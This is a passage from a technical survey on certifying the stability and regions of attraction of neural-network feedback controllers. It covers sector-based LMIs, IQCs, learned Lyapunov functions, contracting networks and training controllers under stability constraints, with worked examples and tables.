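If a state is in the ellipsoid, the second condition puts the first-layer pre-activations in their intervals, so all the deeper ones are in theirs and every sector bound holds. The first condition then implies that $V$ decreases, so the next state is also in the ellipsoid. By induction, the loop never leaves the ellipsoid. Since the first condition is strict, $V$ falls at every step by at least a fixed multiple of $\|\tilde x\|^2$, so $\tilde x$ converges to zero. The ellipsoid is therefore an invariant subset of the region of attraction.

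Yin and colleagues look for a large ellipsoid by minimizing the trace of $P$, which is the sum of the inverse squares of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. Maximizing the volume directly would mean minimizing $\log\det P$, which is not a convex problem.

With global sectors, the theorem cannot certify a controller for an unstable plant. If every $\alpha_i$ is zero, the constraints allow $\tilde w = 0$, and the LMI then requires the plant to be stable without feedback. Local sectors do not help with a ReLU whose equilibrium pre-activation is zero, because its sector is $[0,1]$ on every interval around zero. If a ReLU controller has no biases and the equilibrium is at zero, every neuron has zero pre-activation there, so certifying the controller for an unstable plant requires constraints beyond sectors.

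### Choosing the interval for the first layer

The two conditions depend on each other because we need the sectors to compute the ellipsoid, but the sectors are valid only on intervals that must contain the pre-activations produced by states in the ellipsoid. Larger $\delta_i$ leave more room for the ellipsoid but loosen the sectors. Yin and colleagues avoid this circularity by fixing the intervals before they solve the program. They use the same $\delta$ for every first-layer neuron, try a grid of values up to the largest for which the LMIs are feasible, and keep the largest ellipsoid.

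In the scalar loop, the best choice is the largest possible interval. That changes when we add a second state:

$$x^+ = 1.2x + y - \tanh(x), \qquad y^+ = \tfrac12 y .$$

Because there is only one neuron, the S-lemma reduces the first condition to two linear loops, one for each end of the sector. We can then compute the largest certified ellipse for each interval $[-\delta,\delta]$.

| $\delta$ | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.7 | 4.9 | limit at 4.9995 |
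|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of the ellipse | 7.8 | 14.1 | 20.0 | 22.3 | 21.9 | 19.6 |

The area is greatest at about 4.7. As the value approaches 4.9995, the sector allows gains that barely shrink $x$, and fewer matrices $P$ satisfy the LMI.

The true region of attraction of this loop is unbounded, so no ellipse can match it. For any fixed $y$, the next $x$ is an increasing function of $x$ that takes every real value. We can therefore run the loop backward from a convergent state with $x = 0$ and a very small $y$. Each backward step doubles $y$, so we can reach convergent states with $y$ as large as we like. Polynomial Lyapunov functions could approximate such a region better, but they lead to larger semidefinite programs.

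In higher dimensions, ellipsoids can also fit a bounded region of attraction poorly, just as they can with output sets. Six independent copies of the scalar loop have a six-dimensional cube as their region of attraction, and an ellipsoid inside it fills at most about 8% of its volume. Additional neurons also add conservatism. The sector constraints allow every neuron to respond with its lowest slope at once, even though there may be no single state that pushes all of them to the ends of their intervals, and the S-procedure is no longer guaranteed to be lossless.

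### Uncertain and nonlinear plants

A second theorem covers plants with an unknown or nonlinear part $\Delta$, which takes a signal $p$ from the plant and returns a signal $q$:

$$x^+ = Ax+B_1q+B_2u, \qquad p = Cx+D_1q+D_2u, \qquad q = \Delta(p).$$

An IQC describes $\Delta$. In the time-domain form that Yin and colleagues use, $p$ and $q$ pass through a stable linear filter with state $\psi$ and output $r$, and

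$$\sum_{t=0}^{N} r_t^\top M r_t \ge 0 \quad\text{for every } N \ge 0 .$$

An IQC that holds over every finite horizon, as this one does, is called hard.

The Lyapunov function is now quadratic in $x$ and $\psi$ together. The first condition gains the term $r^\top Mr$, and $M$ can be a variable too. Adding the resulting inequalities from time 0 to $N$ shows that $V$ may rise temporarily but never exceeds its initial value, so the state stays where the local sectors hold. A soft IQC holds only over an infinite horizon, so it would not prevent the state from temporarily leaving this region, and the sectors might fail outside it. The filter starts at $\psi = 0$, so the certified set of initial states is the slice of the ellipsoid with $\psi = 0$. This theorem assumes that the equilibrium is at the origin and that $\Delta$ returns zero for a zero input.

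$\Delta$ can also represent a known nonlinearity. For a pendulum, we can write $\sin\theta = \theta-(\theta-\sin\theta)$ and treat the bracketed term as $\Delta(\theta)$. For angles up to 0.73 radians, this term lies in the sector $[0,\,0.087]$ and has slopes between 0 and 0.2548. The certified ellipsoid must then also contain only angles in this range.

### Slopes across time steps

A static sector compares each neuron with its equilibrium only. As in the Zames–Falb method, we can also compare the same neuron at two different times. Suppose its slopes lie in $[m,L]$ on the interval in question and its equilibrium is at zero. The quantities $s_t = w_t-mv_t$ and $z_t = Lv_t-w_t$ are both nondecreasing functions of $v_t$, so they rise and fall together. The off-by-one IQC states that

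$$\sum_{t=0}^{N} s_t\,(z_t-z_{t-1}) \ge 0, \qquad z_{-1} = 0 .$$

The convexity argument for Zames–Falb multipliers also proves this. Let $H(z)$ be the integral of $s$, as a function of $z$, from zero to $z$. The sum is at least $H(z_N)$, and $H \ge 0$, so the sum is nonnegative and the constraint is hard. The same argument works for longer delays.

An acausal multiplier compares $s_t$ with a later value, for instance $s_t(z_t-z_{t+1})$. The sum of these terms over time is bounded below only by $H(z_0)-H(z_{N+1})$, which may be negative at a finite time. We can still use such a constraint if $V$ exceeds the largest possible shortfall, so that the state cannot leave the region in the meantime. Yin and colleagues use only hard constraints but note that soft ones could be included.

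Storing the previous value of $z$ adds one state per neuron. For a plant with four states and a network with 64 neurons, $P$ grows from 10 independent entries to 2,346, not counting any filter for the plant's own uncertainty.

### A pendulum and a car

Yin and colleagues tested both theorems' ingredients on controllers with two layers of 32 $\tanh$ neurons, which they trained by reinforcement learning.

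The first controller balances a pendulum of 0.15 kilograms and 0.5 metres with a motor limited to 0.7 newton metres. With $\delta = 0.1$, the program found an ellipse of initial angles and speeds. The first-layer sectors are narrower than $[0.996,1]$ on so short an interval, so this layer is practically linear. The assumption on $\sin\theta$ limits the ellipse to angles of 0.73 radians, or 42 degrees. A pendulum released at rest cannot recover from much more than 70 degrees, because its weight then exerts more torque than the motor can. The assumed range therefore covers a little over half of the angles from which any controller could recover a pendulum at rest. Yin and colleagues plot trajectories inside and outside the region of attraction, but they don't report what fraction of that region the ellipse covers.

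The second controller steers a car travelling at 28 metres per second. The state consists of the distance from the lane edge, the heading error and their rates of change. Steering saturates at 30 degrees, and an unknown linear system with a gain of up to 0.1 disturbs it. Both ellipsoids in the table use $\delta = 0.6$.

| Constraints on the neurons | Trace of $P_x$ | $\det P_x^{-1}$ | Largest feasible $\delta$ |
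|---|---|---|---|
| Local sectors | 4.4 | $3.2\cdot10^5$ | 0.67 |
| Local sectors and off-by-one IQC | 2.9 | $1.1\cdot10^6$ | 1.4 |

$P_x$ is the block of $P$ for the plant's state. The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of the determinant, not to the determinant itself, as the paper states. The off-by-one IQC therefore makes the ellipsoid about 1.9 times as large, not 3.4 times. The comparison at $\delta = 0.6$ may understate the benefit of this IQC, since it also permits a much larger $\delta$.

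These results show that the method works on small trained controllers, but not how close its estimate comes to the true region of attraction. For a system with four states, simulations from a grid of initial states would have given a useful estimate of the true region.

### Positive systems

Some loops have states that can never become negative, such as concentrations or queue lengths. For these positive systems, Aizerman's conjecture holds after all, and the analysis becomes much simpler. Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and Siami (2025), in *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems*, develop a local version for continuous-time loops $\dot x = Ax+B\,\Phi(Cx)$ in which $B$ and $C$ have no negative entries. The network $\Phi$ has to satisfy linear bounds without constant terms,

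$$\Sigma_1y \le \Phi(y) \le \Sigma_2y,$$

for nonnegative $y$ up to some limit $\bar y$. The off-diagonal entries of $A+B\Sigma_1C$ must be nonnegative, which keeps the states nonnegative, and the linear system with matrix $A+B\Sigma_2C$ must be stable.

For nonnegative states, $\dot x \le (A+B\Sigma_2C)x$ in every coordinate, so the linear system $\dot x = (A+B\Sigma_2C)x$ is the worst case, and switching between gains cannot destabilize the loop. The linear function $p^\top x$ also always decreases for some vector $p$ with positive entries, so it replaces the quadratic Lyapunov function.

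Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues propagate linear bounds through the network to find $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, then test the method on an unstable plant with two states and $y = x_1+x_2$. The bounds hold up to $\bar y = 12.2$, and the certified region is $x_1+x_2 \le 5.12$. The computation took half a millisecond, compared with 1.03 seconds for the program of Yin and colleagues, which gave a smaller ellipse.

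Their general formula for the region limits only $Cx$ at the start. That is enough in this example, but not for every $C$. If $y = x_1$, a state with $x_1 = 0$ and a huge $x_2$ satisfies the formula, even though $x_2$ may later push $y$ past $\bar y$. For a single output $y = c^\top x$, a correct condition is

$$p^\top x \le \bar y\,\min_i\frac{p_i}{c_i},$$

where the minimum is over the positive $c_i$. In the example $p$ is approximately $(1,2.4)$, so this condition is $x_1+2.4x_2 \le 12.2$. It certifies more than twice the area of the published region.

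A second method in the paper gives the largest region, an ellipse that took 5.45 seconds to compute, but it checks only sampled points on the boundary, so its result is an estimate and not a proof. Both methods apply only to nonnegative states, whereas the ellipsoid of Yin and colleagues has no such restriction.

### Comparing pairs of trajectories

With nonzero biases or a partly unknown plant, we may not know where the equilibrium is. Wang and colleagues avoid having to locate it by comparing two trajectories of the same loop. Their LMI resembles the first condition above, but uses differences between the two trajectories in place of deviations from the equilibrium, and slope restrictions in place of sectors. If the LMI holds, the distance between any two undisturbed trajectories goes to zero.

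The slope bounds $[0,1]$ hold everywhere, so there is no second condition and the result is global. As with global sectors, however, the constraints allow the network's output to stay constant, so the plant has to be stable by itself. The scalar loop above cannot be certified this way, because it has three equilibria and trajectories that rest at two of them do not approach each other. In their examples, Wang and colleagues add the network to a plant that is already stable or that another controller stabilizes.

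Trajectories that approach each other need not approach a fixed point if the uncertain part varies over time. For example, let $x^+ = g_tx+1$, where the gain $g_t$ alternates between 0 and $\frac12$. All trajectories merge and then alternate between 1 and 1.5 forever. Wang and colleagues construct a counterexample of this kind and point out that if one such trajectory converges, all the others must converge to the same point.

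The same LMI bounds the incremental gain, the largest factor by which the loop can amplify the difference between two disturbance signals, where a signal's size is the square root of its energy. To reduce the size of the LMI for deep networks, Wang and colleagues split it in two. One part proves an incremental quadratic constraint for the whole network, and the other combines this constraint with the plant. Using a plain Lipschitz bound as the constraint gives the small-gain test, which ignores how the network's behavior varies with direction. Wang and colleagues instead allow a general matrix in the constraint and improve it in rounds.

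In each round, a fast Lipschitz algorithm fixes the multipliers of all but the last layer. The remaining LMIs involve only the plant and the last two layers, however deep the network is. The search may miss a certificate that solving the full LMI would find.

The table lists upper bounds on the incremental gain, each computed with the best Lipschitz algorithm that finished for that network. The networks in the first five rows have layers of 50 neurons. The last row is for spacecraft docking, where the controller has two layers of 256 neurons and an output layer of two, and the strength of the thrusters may vary by 5%.

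| Loop | Full LMI | Reduced LMIs | Small gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, 20 layers | 6.48 | 6.51 | 7.40 |
| One state, 100 layers | out of memory | 6.49 | 7.35 |
| One state, 5,000 layers | out of memory | 6.92 | 7.61 |
| Five states, 20 layers | 7.76 | 7.91 | 9.82 |
| Five states, 5,000 layers | out of memory | 7.72 | 10.29 |
| Docking | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.79 |

When the full LMI fits in memory, the reduced LMI gives bounds within 7% of the full LMI's, while the small-gain bounds are up to 56% higher. The reduction makes depth much less of an obstacle for global guarantees. It doesn't carry over directly to regions of attraction, because local sectors would need pre-activation intervals in every layer, and those intervals widen with depth.

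### Learned Lyapunov functions

One can also train a second neural network to serve as the Lyapunov function and let a CROWN-type verifier check it. Li and colleagues describe this approach for α,β-CROWN. Let $g$ be the map from one state to the next, and let $V$ be zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, which a suitable network architecture can guarantee. Since the verifier works on boxes, the user chooses a box $\mathcal{B}$ around the equilibrium, a level $\rho$ and a rate $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. The verifier then has to prove for every $x$ in $\mathcal{B}$ that

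$$V(x) \ge \rho \quad\text{or}\quad \big(V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)V(x) \ \text{ and }\ g(x) \in \mathcal{B}\big).$$

If this holds, the same induction as before shows that all states in the box with $V(x) < \rho$ belong to the region of attraction. The first alternative matters because many valid Lyapunov functions do not decrease in the corners of the box, where nothing needs to be proved.

This approach is more flexible than the semidefinite program. The plant can be nonlinear without rewriting, the region can have any shape that the network $V$ can represent, and splitting the box tightens the bounds as far as computing time allows. But the verifier only checks a candidate $V$, and finding one is a nonconvex training problem that may fail. Solving the semidefinite program produces both $P$ and the proof. Splitting the state space also becomes harder with each additional state.

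Verifiers based on linear bounds have difficulty at the equilibrium, where both sides of the decrease condition are zero. Any looseness in the bounds on the cell containing the equilibrium makes the check fail, however small the cell. In practice, users accept a small tolerance or exclude a neighbourhood of the equilibrium. For continuous-time loops, Li and colleagues give a condition that proves only that trajectories enter a small inner set $V \le c_1$ and stay there.

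Offset sectors don't have this problem, since their expressions are exactly zero at the equilibrium. One could therefore combine the two methods. A semidefinite program would certify a small ellipsoid in which the neurons are nearly linear and the sectors are tight, and the CROWN-type verifier would prove that every trajectory from a larger region enters the ellipsoid. The ellipsoid only needs to contain the inner set, so its conservatism would hardly affect the final region.

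## Training controllers under stability constraints

The Lyapunov conditions for a feedback loop assume that the controller's weights are fixed, and a failure to satisfy them doesn't indicate how to change the weights. If the weights were unknowns too, one optimization could find both a controller and its certificate, but the conditions would no longer be LMIs.

### Why the joint search is not convex

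Put the equilibrium at zero and take a network without biases, so that the loop is

$$x^+ = Ax+BKw, \qquad v = N_xx+N_ww, \qquad w = \phi(v),$$

where $K$, $N_x$ and $N_w$ contain only weights. The Lyapunov function at the next step is $(Ax+BKw)^\top P(Ax+BKw)$, so $K$ appears on both sides of $P$. In the sector constraints, the multipliers in $\Lambda$ multiply $N_x$ and $N_w$. These products are affine in $P$ and $\Lambda$ only while the weights stay fixed.

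The products reflect nonconvexity in the problem itself. Suppose a $\tanh$ network without biases stabilizes an unstable plant. Reversing the signs of its first two weight matrices gives the same controller, because $\tanh$ is odd. But averaging the weights of the two networks makes both matrices zero, so the control is always zero and the plant stays unstable. The set of stabilizing weights is therefore not convex.

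### Centring the sectors

A change of variables can still make the certificate condition convex. Yin, Seiler and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees*, begin with a loop transformation, which splits each neuron into an average gain and a remainder. If neuron $i$ has the sector $[\alpha_i,\beta_i]$, write

$$w_i = \frac{\alpha_i+\beta_i}{2}\,v_i+\frac{\beta_i-\alpha_i}{2}\,z_i .$$

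The sector bound then becomes $v_i^2-z_i^2 \ge 0$. For example, the earlier loop $x^+ = 1.2x-\tanh(x)$ becomes $x^+ = 0.319x-0.119z$ with $|z| \le |x|$ on $[-1,1]$, so one step shrinks the state to at most 0.438 of its size.

Eliminating $w$ gives the network in a new form,

$$\begin{bmatrix} u\\ v\end{bmatrix} = \Theta\begin{bmatrix} x\\ z\end{bmatrix}, \qquad \begin{bmatrix} x^+\\ v\end{bmatrix} = G\begin{bmatrix} x\\ z\end{bmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{bmatrix} A&0\\ 0&0\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix} B&0\\ 0&I\end{bmatrix}\Theta .$$

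With $M = \mathrm{diag}(P,\Lambda)$, the weighted sum of the Lyapunov decrease and the sector constraints is negative exactly when $G^\top MG-M \prec 0$. A Schur complement separates the two copies of $G$. Multiplying the result on both sides by $\mathrm{diag}(M^{-1},I)$ and writing $Q = M^{-1}$ leaves

$$\begin{bmatrix} Q & QG^\top\\ GQ & Q\end{bmatrix} \succ 0 .$$

The only remaining product of unknowns is $\Theta Q$. Substituting $L = \Theta Q$ makes the condition an LMI in $Q$ and $L$, and solving it gives $\Theta = LQ^{-1}$.

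Centring matters because an uncentred sector contributes the term $-\alpha_i\beta_iv_i^2$, which has the wrong sign for the Schur complement. Earlier training methods avoided this term by setting $\alpha_i = 0$, but such sectors cannot certify a network that must stabilize an unstable plant.

### Learning from an expert

Imitation learning trains a network to reproduce the actions of an expert, here a conventional controller. The user specifies a polytope of permitted states. Interval bound propagation over the smallest box containing this polytope gives the sectors, and a further linear constraint on $Q$ keeps the certified ellipsoid inside the polytope.

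Let $W$ denote the network's weights and $\Theta(W)$ their transformed form. The training problem is

$$\min_{W,Q,L}\ \eta_1\,\mathrm{loss}(W)-\eta_2\log\det Q_1 \quad\text{subject to the LMIs and}\quad \Theta(W)\,Q = L,$$

where the loss is the mean squared difference from the expert's actions and $Q_1 = P^{-1}$. The second term rewards a large ellipsoid, whose volume is proportional to $\sqrt{\det Q_1}$. Maximizing the volume was not convex in $P$, but it is convex in $Q_1$.

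The equation $\Theta(W)Q = L$ is still nonconvex, because not every $\Theta$ comes from a feedforward network. In the sign-reversal example with one hidden layer, averaging the two transformed networks preserves their linear feedback from $x$ to $u$ but removes all the neurons. A feedforward network can't produce the averaged $\Theta$, because its $u$ depends on $x$ only through neurons.

Yin and colleagues train the controller with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which repeats three steps. First, gradient descent updates the weights to reduce the loss and the mismatch between $\Theta(W)Q$ and $L$. Next, a semidefinite program updates $Q$ and $L$. The third step adds the remaining mismatch to a running total, which makes later updates penalize the mismatch more heavily. ADMM has no general convergence guarantee for this kind of problem.

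They tried it on three linear plants, with $\eta_1 = 100$ and two hidden layers of $\tanh$ neurons.

| Plant | Expert | Neurons per layer | $\eta_2$ | Final mismatch in $\Theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2 states | predictive controller | 10 | 5 | 0.17 |
| Model aircraft, 2 states | linear-quadratic regulator | 16 | 5 and 20 | not reported |
| Car steering, 4 states | predictive controller | 10 | 100 and 500 | 0.14 and 0.08 |

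For the car, raising $\eta_2$ increased $\det Q_1$ from 543 to 663, so the ellipsoid's volume grew by about 10%, but the simulated steering followed the expert less closely. The aircraft controllers showed the same trade-off. Yin and colleagues present the imitation errors only in plots and do not train a network without the constraints for comparison, so it remains unknown how much the guarantee reduces imitation accuracy. The networks ran faster than the predictive controller, with 500 steps of the car taking about 0.012 seconds instead of 0.38.

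For the aircraft, both networks had larger certified ellipses than the expert. The ellipses only show where each controller provably respects the state limits. The expert still converges from every state, because its loop is linear and stable.

The mismatch is a more serious problem because the LMI certifies $LQ^{-1}$, but the deployed network has the matrix $\Theta(W)$. For the pendulum, a purely proportional controller needs a gain above 0.736 newton metres per radian to overcome gravity. If the whole mismatch of 0.17 fell on this gain, the error would be 23% of that minimum. Before trusting such a network, one should fix its weights and solve the region-of-attraction LMI of Yin and colleagues again. The imitation-learning paper doesn't describe this check. Its pendulum certificate also applies only to a linear model, although the permitted angles reach 2.5 radians, where the gravitational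 torque in that model is four times the true value.

### Recurrent controllers for partly observed plants

A controller often measures only part of the state, $y = Cx$, and needs memory to estimate the rest. Gu, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems*, use a recurrent network with an internal state $\xi$:

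$$\begin{aligned} \xi^+ &= A_K\xi+B_{K1}w+B_{K2}y, & u &= C_{K1}\xi+D_{K1}w+D_{K2}y,\\ v &= C_{K2}\xi+D_{K3}y, & w &= \phi(v). \end{aligned}$$

This controller has linear paths that bypass the neurons. After centring, its parameters remain free and correspond one-to-one to the original ones, so there is no mismatch to remove. But the change of variables fails under partial observation, because the controller's parameters now multiply $C$ before $Q$ and generally can't be recovered from the product.

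Gu and colleagues keep the parameters as unknowns and go back to the Schur complement, where $M = Q^{-1}$ is the only nonlinear term. For any symmetric matrix $\bar M$,

$$Q^{-1} \succeq 2\bar M-\bar MQ\bar M,$$

because the difference equals $(Q^{-1}-\bar M)\,Q\,(Q^{-1}-\bar M)$. For single numbers, this says that the curve $1/q$ lies above its tangent at $q = 1/\bar m$. Replacing $Q^{-1}$ by the right-hand side gives the LMI

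$$\begin{bmatrix} 2\bar M-\bar MQ\bar M & G^\top\\ G & Q\end{bmatrix} \succeq 0 .$$

Multiplying the Lyapunov part of the upper left block by $\rho^2$ enforces exponential convergence at rate $\rho$. For fixed $\bar M$, the admissible parameters form a convex set, and every controller in that set has a certificate.

Training uses policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method that estimates from sampled runs how each parameter affects the reward. After every gradient step, a semidefinite program projects the parameters onto the convex set. The new $Q^{-1}$ then becomes $\bar M$ for the next projection. The tangent touches the curve at that point, so the current controller satisfies the next LMI and the projection is always feasible. The earlier Colorado State algorithm moved the weights only within a box around their current values. Gu and colleagues' method can take larger steps because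 the Lyapunov matrix changes together with the weights.

They tested the method on six simulated tasks: a linear and a nonlinear pendulum, a cart with a pole, a two-link pendulum with one motor, car steering, and frequency control of a power grid with ten generators. Most controllers had 16 neurons and 16 internal states, and the grid's had 20 of each. With this method, the trajectories converged in all six tasks. With plain policy gradient, some trajectories diverged in every task except car steering, where the plant is stable by itself.

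On three tasks, training reached its best reward after a single projection, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the plant model. The first $\bar M$ comes from a standard LMI design for linear controllers, while plain policy gradient uses no model. A comparison with that linear controller would have shown how much the neurons contribute.

Gu and colleagues set $\rho = 1$ for both pendulums, so their certificates prove that the state stays bounded but not that it converges. The nonlinear pendulum's certificate is also only local, because its sector is valid only up to 1.4 radians. The global $\tanh$ sectors allow every neuron to output zero, so a certificate with $\rho < 1$ requires the controller's linear part to stabilize the plant on its own.

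The projection also scales badly. For the pendulum it has 1,020 unknowns, mostly controller parameters, and this number grows with the square of the network's size. Solving time usually grows with the cube of the number of unknowns, so doubling the network's size would multiply the time by 64.

### Disturbances and uncertain plants

Stability alone says little about how far a gust of wind can push an aircraft off course. Dissipativity covers such requirements. A system with disturbance $d$ and performance output $e$ is dissipative for a supply rate $s(d,e)$ if some storage function $S \ge 0$ satisfies

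$$S(x(T))-S(x(0)) \le \int_0^T s(d(t),e(t))\,dt \quad\text{for all } T \ge 0 .$$

The storage function serves as a Lyapunov function, and the supply rate $s$ sets the requirement. With $s = 0$, the storage never increases. With $s = \gamma^2\|d\|^2-\|e\|^2$, if the loop starts with zero storage, the energy of $e$ is at most $\gamma^2$ times the energy of the disturbance $d$.

Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*, train controllers under this requirement. Their plant is a continuous-time linear system connected to a block $\Delta$ of nonlinearities and unmodelled dynamics. Hard IQCs describe $\Delta$. A quadratic storage function $S$ certifies the loop if the rate of change of $S$, minus the supply rate, plus the weighted constraints on $\Delta$ and the neurons, is never positive. Integrating this condition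 over time gives the dissipation inequality.

Their controller extends that of Gu and colleagues by letting neurons take one another's outputs as inputs at the same instant, with $v = C_{K2}\xi+D_Kw+D_{K3}y$. This form includes ordinary multilayer networks. In general it defines $w$ only implicitly, and the equation needs a unique solution. A single ReLU with $w = \mathrm{ReLU}(c+w)$ doesn't have one when $c \geq 0$, since every nonnegative $w$ is a solution at $c = 0$ and none exists for positive $c$. Making one of the matrix conditions strict rules out such cases.

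Junnarkar and colleagues derive a convex form of the condition and project onto it during reinforcement learning. They demonstrate the method on an inverted pendulum and a flexible rod mounted on a cart. In the rod example, a designer can use a simple model and let the uncertainty block $\Delta$ cover the dynamics the model omits. The reward may come from a more detailed simulator, but the guarantee holds only if the real plant fits the design model and its uncertainty.

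### Parameters that always satisfy the constraint

Revay, Wang and Manchester developed recurrent equilibrium networks, which avoid projection by building the certificate into the parameters. These networks have the same implicit form and are contracting by construction, which means that two copies receiving the same inputs approach each other from any initial states.

Let $D_K$ have nonzero entries only below the diagonal, so that we can compute the neurons one after another. Write $A_K = E^{-1}F$ and $B_{K1} = E^{-1}\bar B$. For activations with slopes in $[0,1]$, the network is contracting if

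$$H = \begin{bmatrix} E+E^\top-P & -C_{K2}^\top\Lambda & F^\top\\ -\Lambda C_{K2} & 2\Lambda-\Lambda D_K-D_K^\top\Lambda & \bar B^\top\\ F & \bar B & P\end{bmatrix} \succ 0 .$$

The proof applies incremental constraints to the neurons and uses $\Delta\xi^\top E^\top P^{-1}E\,\Delta\xi$ as the Lyapunov function for the difference $\Delta\xi$ between two runs. It also needs $E^\top P^{-1}E \succeq E+E^\top-P$, a matrix version of the tangent inequality.

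Normally one would look for parameters that make $H$ positive definite. The construction works in the other direction. Choose any matrix $X$, set $H = X^\top X+\epsilon I$ with a small $\epsilon > 0$, and read the network off the blocks:

- The last row of blocks gives $F$, $\bar B$ and $P$.
- Half the diagonal of the middle block is $\Lambda$, and the entries below that diagonal are those of $-\Lambda D_K$.
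- The block to the left of the middle one gives $C_{K2}$.
- $E$ is half the sum of the top left block and $P$, plus any skew-symmetric matrix.

Every choice of $X$ produces a contracting network, so ordinary gradient descent can train the entries of $X$ without constraints. The biases and the matrices for the network's inputs and outputs are also unconstrained. This parameterization includes every network that the LMI can certify, because multiplying any positive definite $H$ by a suitable positive number gives it the required form without changing the network.

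A contracting controller can still destabilize a plant. For a linear plant, the Youla–Kučera construction solves this by adding the network to an existing controller that estimates the state:

$$\hat x^+ = A\hat x+Bu+L_o(y-C\hat x), \qquad u = -K_0\hat x+\tilde u .$$

The network receives the prediction error $y-C\hat x$ and returns the correction $\tilde u$. Subtracting the estimator's equation from the plant's gives

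$$(x-\hat x)^+ = (A-L_oC)(x-\hat x).$$

The correction cancels out, so the network cannot influence its own input and adds no feedback loop that could cause instability. The prediction error decays to zero, the network settles, and the original controller brings the plant to rest. If the network outputs zero at rest, the equilibrium is unchanged.

The cancellation requires an exact model. If the plant differs from the model, the correction affects the prediction error, which creates a feedback loop, and the proof then also needs a bound on the network's gain. Junnarkar and colleagues note that one version of this approach handles only linear plants, while another handles nonlinear plants but assumes a stabilizing base controller. Their own projection method requires neither a linear plant nor a stabilizing base controller.

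### Training with counterexamples

In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) certify the controller only after training it. They use quadratic constraints only for the unknown part of the plant. The verifier α,β-CROWN analyses everything known, including the network, the sine in a pendulum's equation and the motor's torque limit.

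The certificate consists of a storage function $V$ and a level $\rho$. For every state with $V(x) \le \rho$, every disturbance up to a given size and every uncertainty that satisfies its quadratic constraint, the next state $x^+$ must satisfy

$$V(x^+) \le \rho \qquad\text{and}\qquad V(x^+)-V(x) \le s(d,e).$$

The first condition makes the region invariant, and the second is the dissipation inequality for one step. $V$ is a quadratic form multiplied by a bounded factor set by a second neural network, so the region does not have to be an ellipsoid.

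Training starts from a controller and a quadratic storage function designed with LMIs. In each round, gradient descent searches for states, disturbances and uncertainties that violate the conditions. The loss penalizes violations at these points and at random points, and includes a term that encourages a larger region. When the search finds no violations for several rounds, the domain is enlarged by an amount based on simulated trajectories. After training, α,β-CROWN is used to search for the largest $\rho$ it can verify.

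The experiments use a pendulum with a torque limit of 0.75 newton metres and a ReLU controller with eight neurons and two internal states. The first experiment requires an energy-gain bound with $\gamma = 100$ under disturbances of up to 10% of the torque limit. The second requires stability when the applied torque may differ from the commanded torque by up to 25%. The table gives the area of the certified region in the plane of angle and angular speed, in rad²/s.

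| Method | Area, gain bound | Total time | Area, uncertain torque | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMI, initial controller | 0.16 | 2 s | 0.80 | 2 s |
| α,β-CROWN, same controller and $V$ | 8.2 | 9 min | 6.0 | 21 min |
| Training $V$ only | 10.8 | 36 min | 7.1 | 106 min |
| Training $V$ and the controller | 12.5 | 32 min | 8.1 | 115 min |

Most of the 78-fold increase over the LMI's region comes from changing the verifier, which alone accounts for a factor of 51. Training enlarges the region by another 52%. The comparison also puts the LMI at a disadvantage, because it kept the initial quadratic function and optimized only its level and the sectors. It might have certified a larger region with $P$ free.

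α,β-CROWN itself lost little precision. For the final controller and $V$ in the first experiment, the counterexample search limits the region to an area of 13.1, so the certified 12.5 is within 5% of the best possible.

However, the proof has two gaps. As with learned Lyapunov functions, the verifier leaves out a ball around the equilibrium, here of radius 0.03, where the dissipation inequality could fail. It also checks only a box that Junnarkar and colleagues fit around the region by sampling and then enlarge by a small margin, so any part of the region outside the box would go unchecked. Another run of the verifier could show that there is no such part by proving $V > \rho$ in the rest of a larger box known to contain the region.

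### Choosing a strategy

The methods differ in which controllers they exclude, how much computation each update takes, and when the guarantee becomes valid.

| Strategy | Controllers it excludes | Work per update | When the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternation | those with biases or without a quadratic certificate | a round of gradient training and a semidefinite program | at the end, if the mismatch is zero or a separate check succeeds |
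| Projection | those without a quadratic certificate | a gradient step and a semidefinite program | after every projection |
| Built-in parametrization | those whose added network is not contracting | a gradient step and some matrix algebra | throughout training |
| Counterexamples | those the final verifier cannot certify | a gradient step and a search for violations | after verification |

Alternation leaves out the biases, which makes a $\tanh$ network an odd function, so it cannot imitate an expert whose responses to opposite deviations are not equal and opposite. Engineers use integrators to remove constant errors, but a contracting network cannot contain one because an integrator stores a value indefinitely. In the Youla–Kučera construction, the base controller can supply the integrator.

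Adding a barrier to the loss can keep an LMI satisfied during training with less computation than solving a semidefinite program at each update. The barrier is the same log-determinant term that interior-point solvers use. Each update then needs a matrix factorization instead, and it must be small enough not to cross the boundary of the feasible set. Junnarkar and colleagues credit Pauli and colleagues with using this idea for training under semidefinite constraints.

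A guarantee during training matters most when the controller learns on a physical machine, where one unstable trial can cause damage. Projection and built-in parametrizations suit this case, but their certificates don't account for the random actions that policy gradient methods add to explore. These actions act as a disturbance, and if the certificate is only local, they can push the state out of the region where it holds. In a simulator unstable trials do no harm, so a user can train without stability constraints and use the computation to verify the final network instead.
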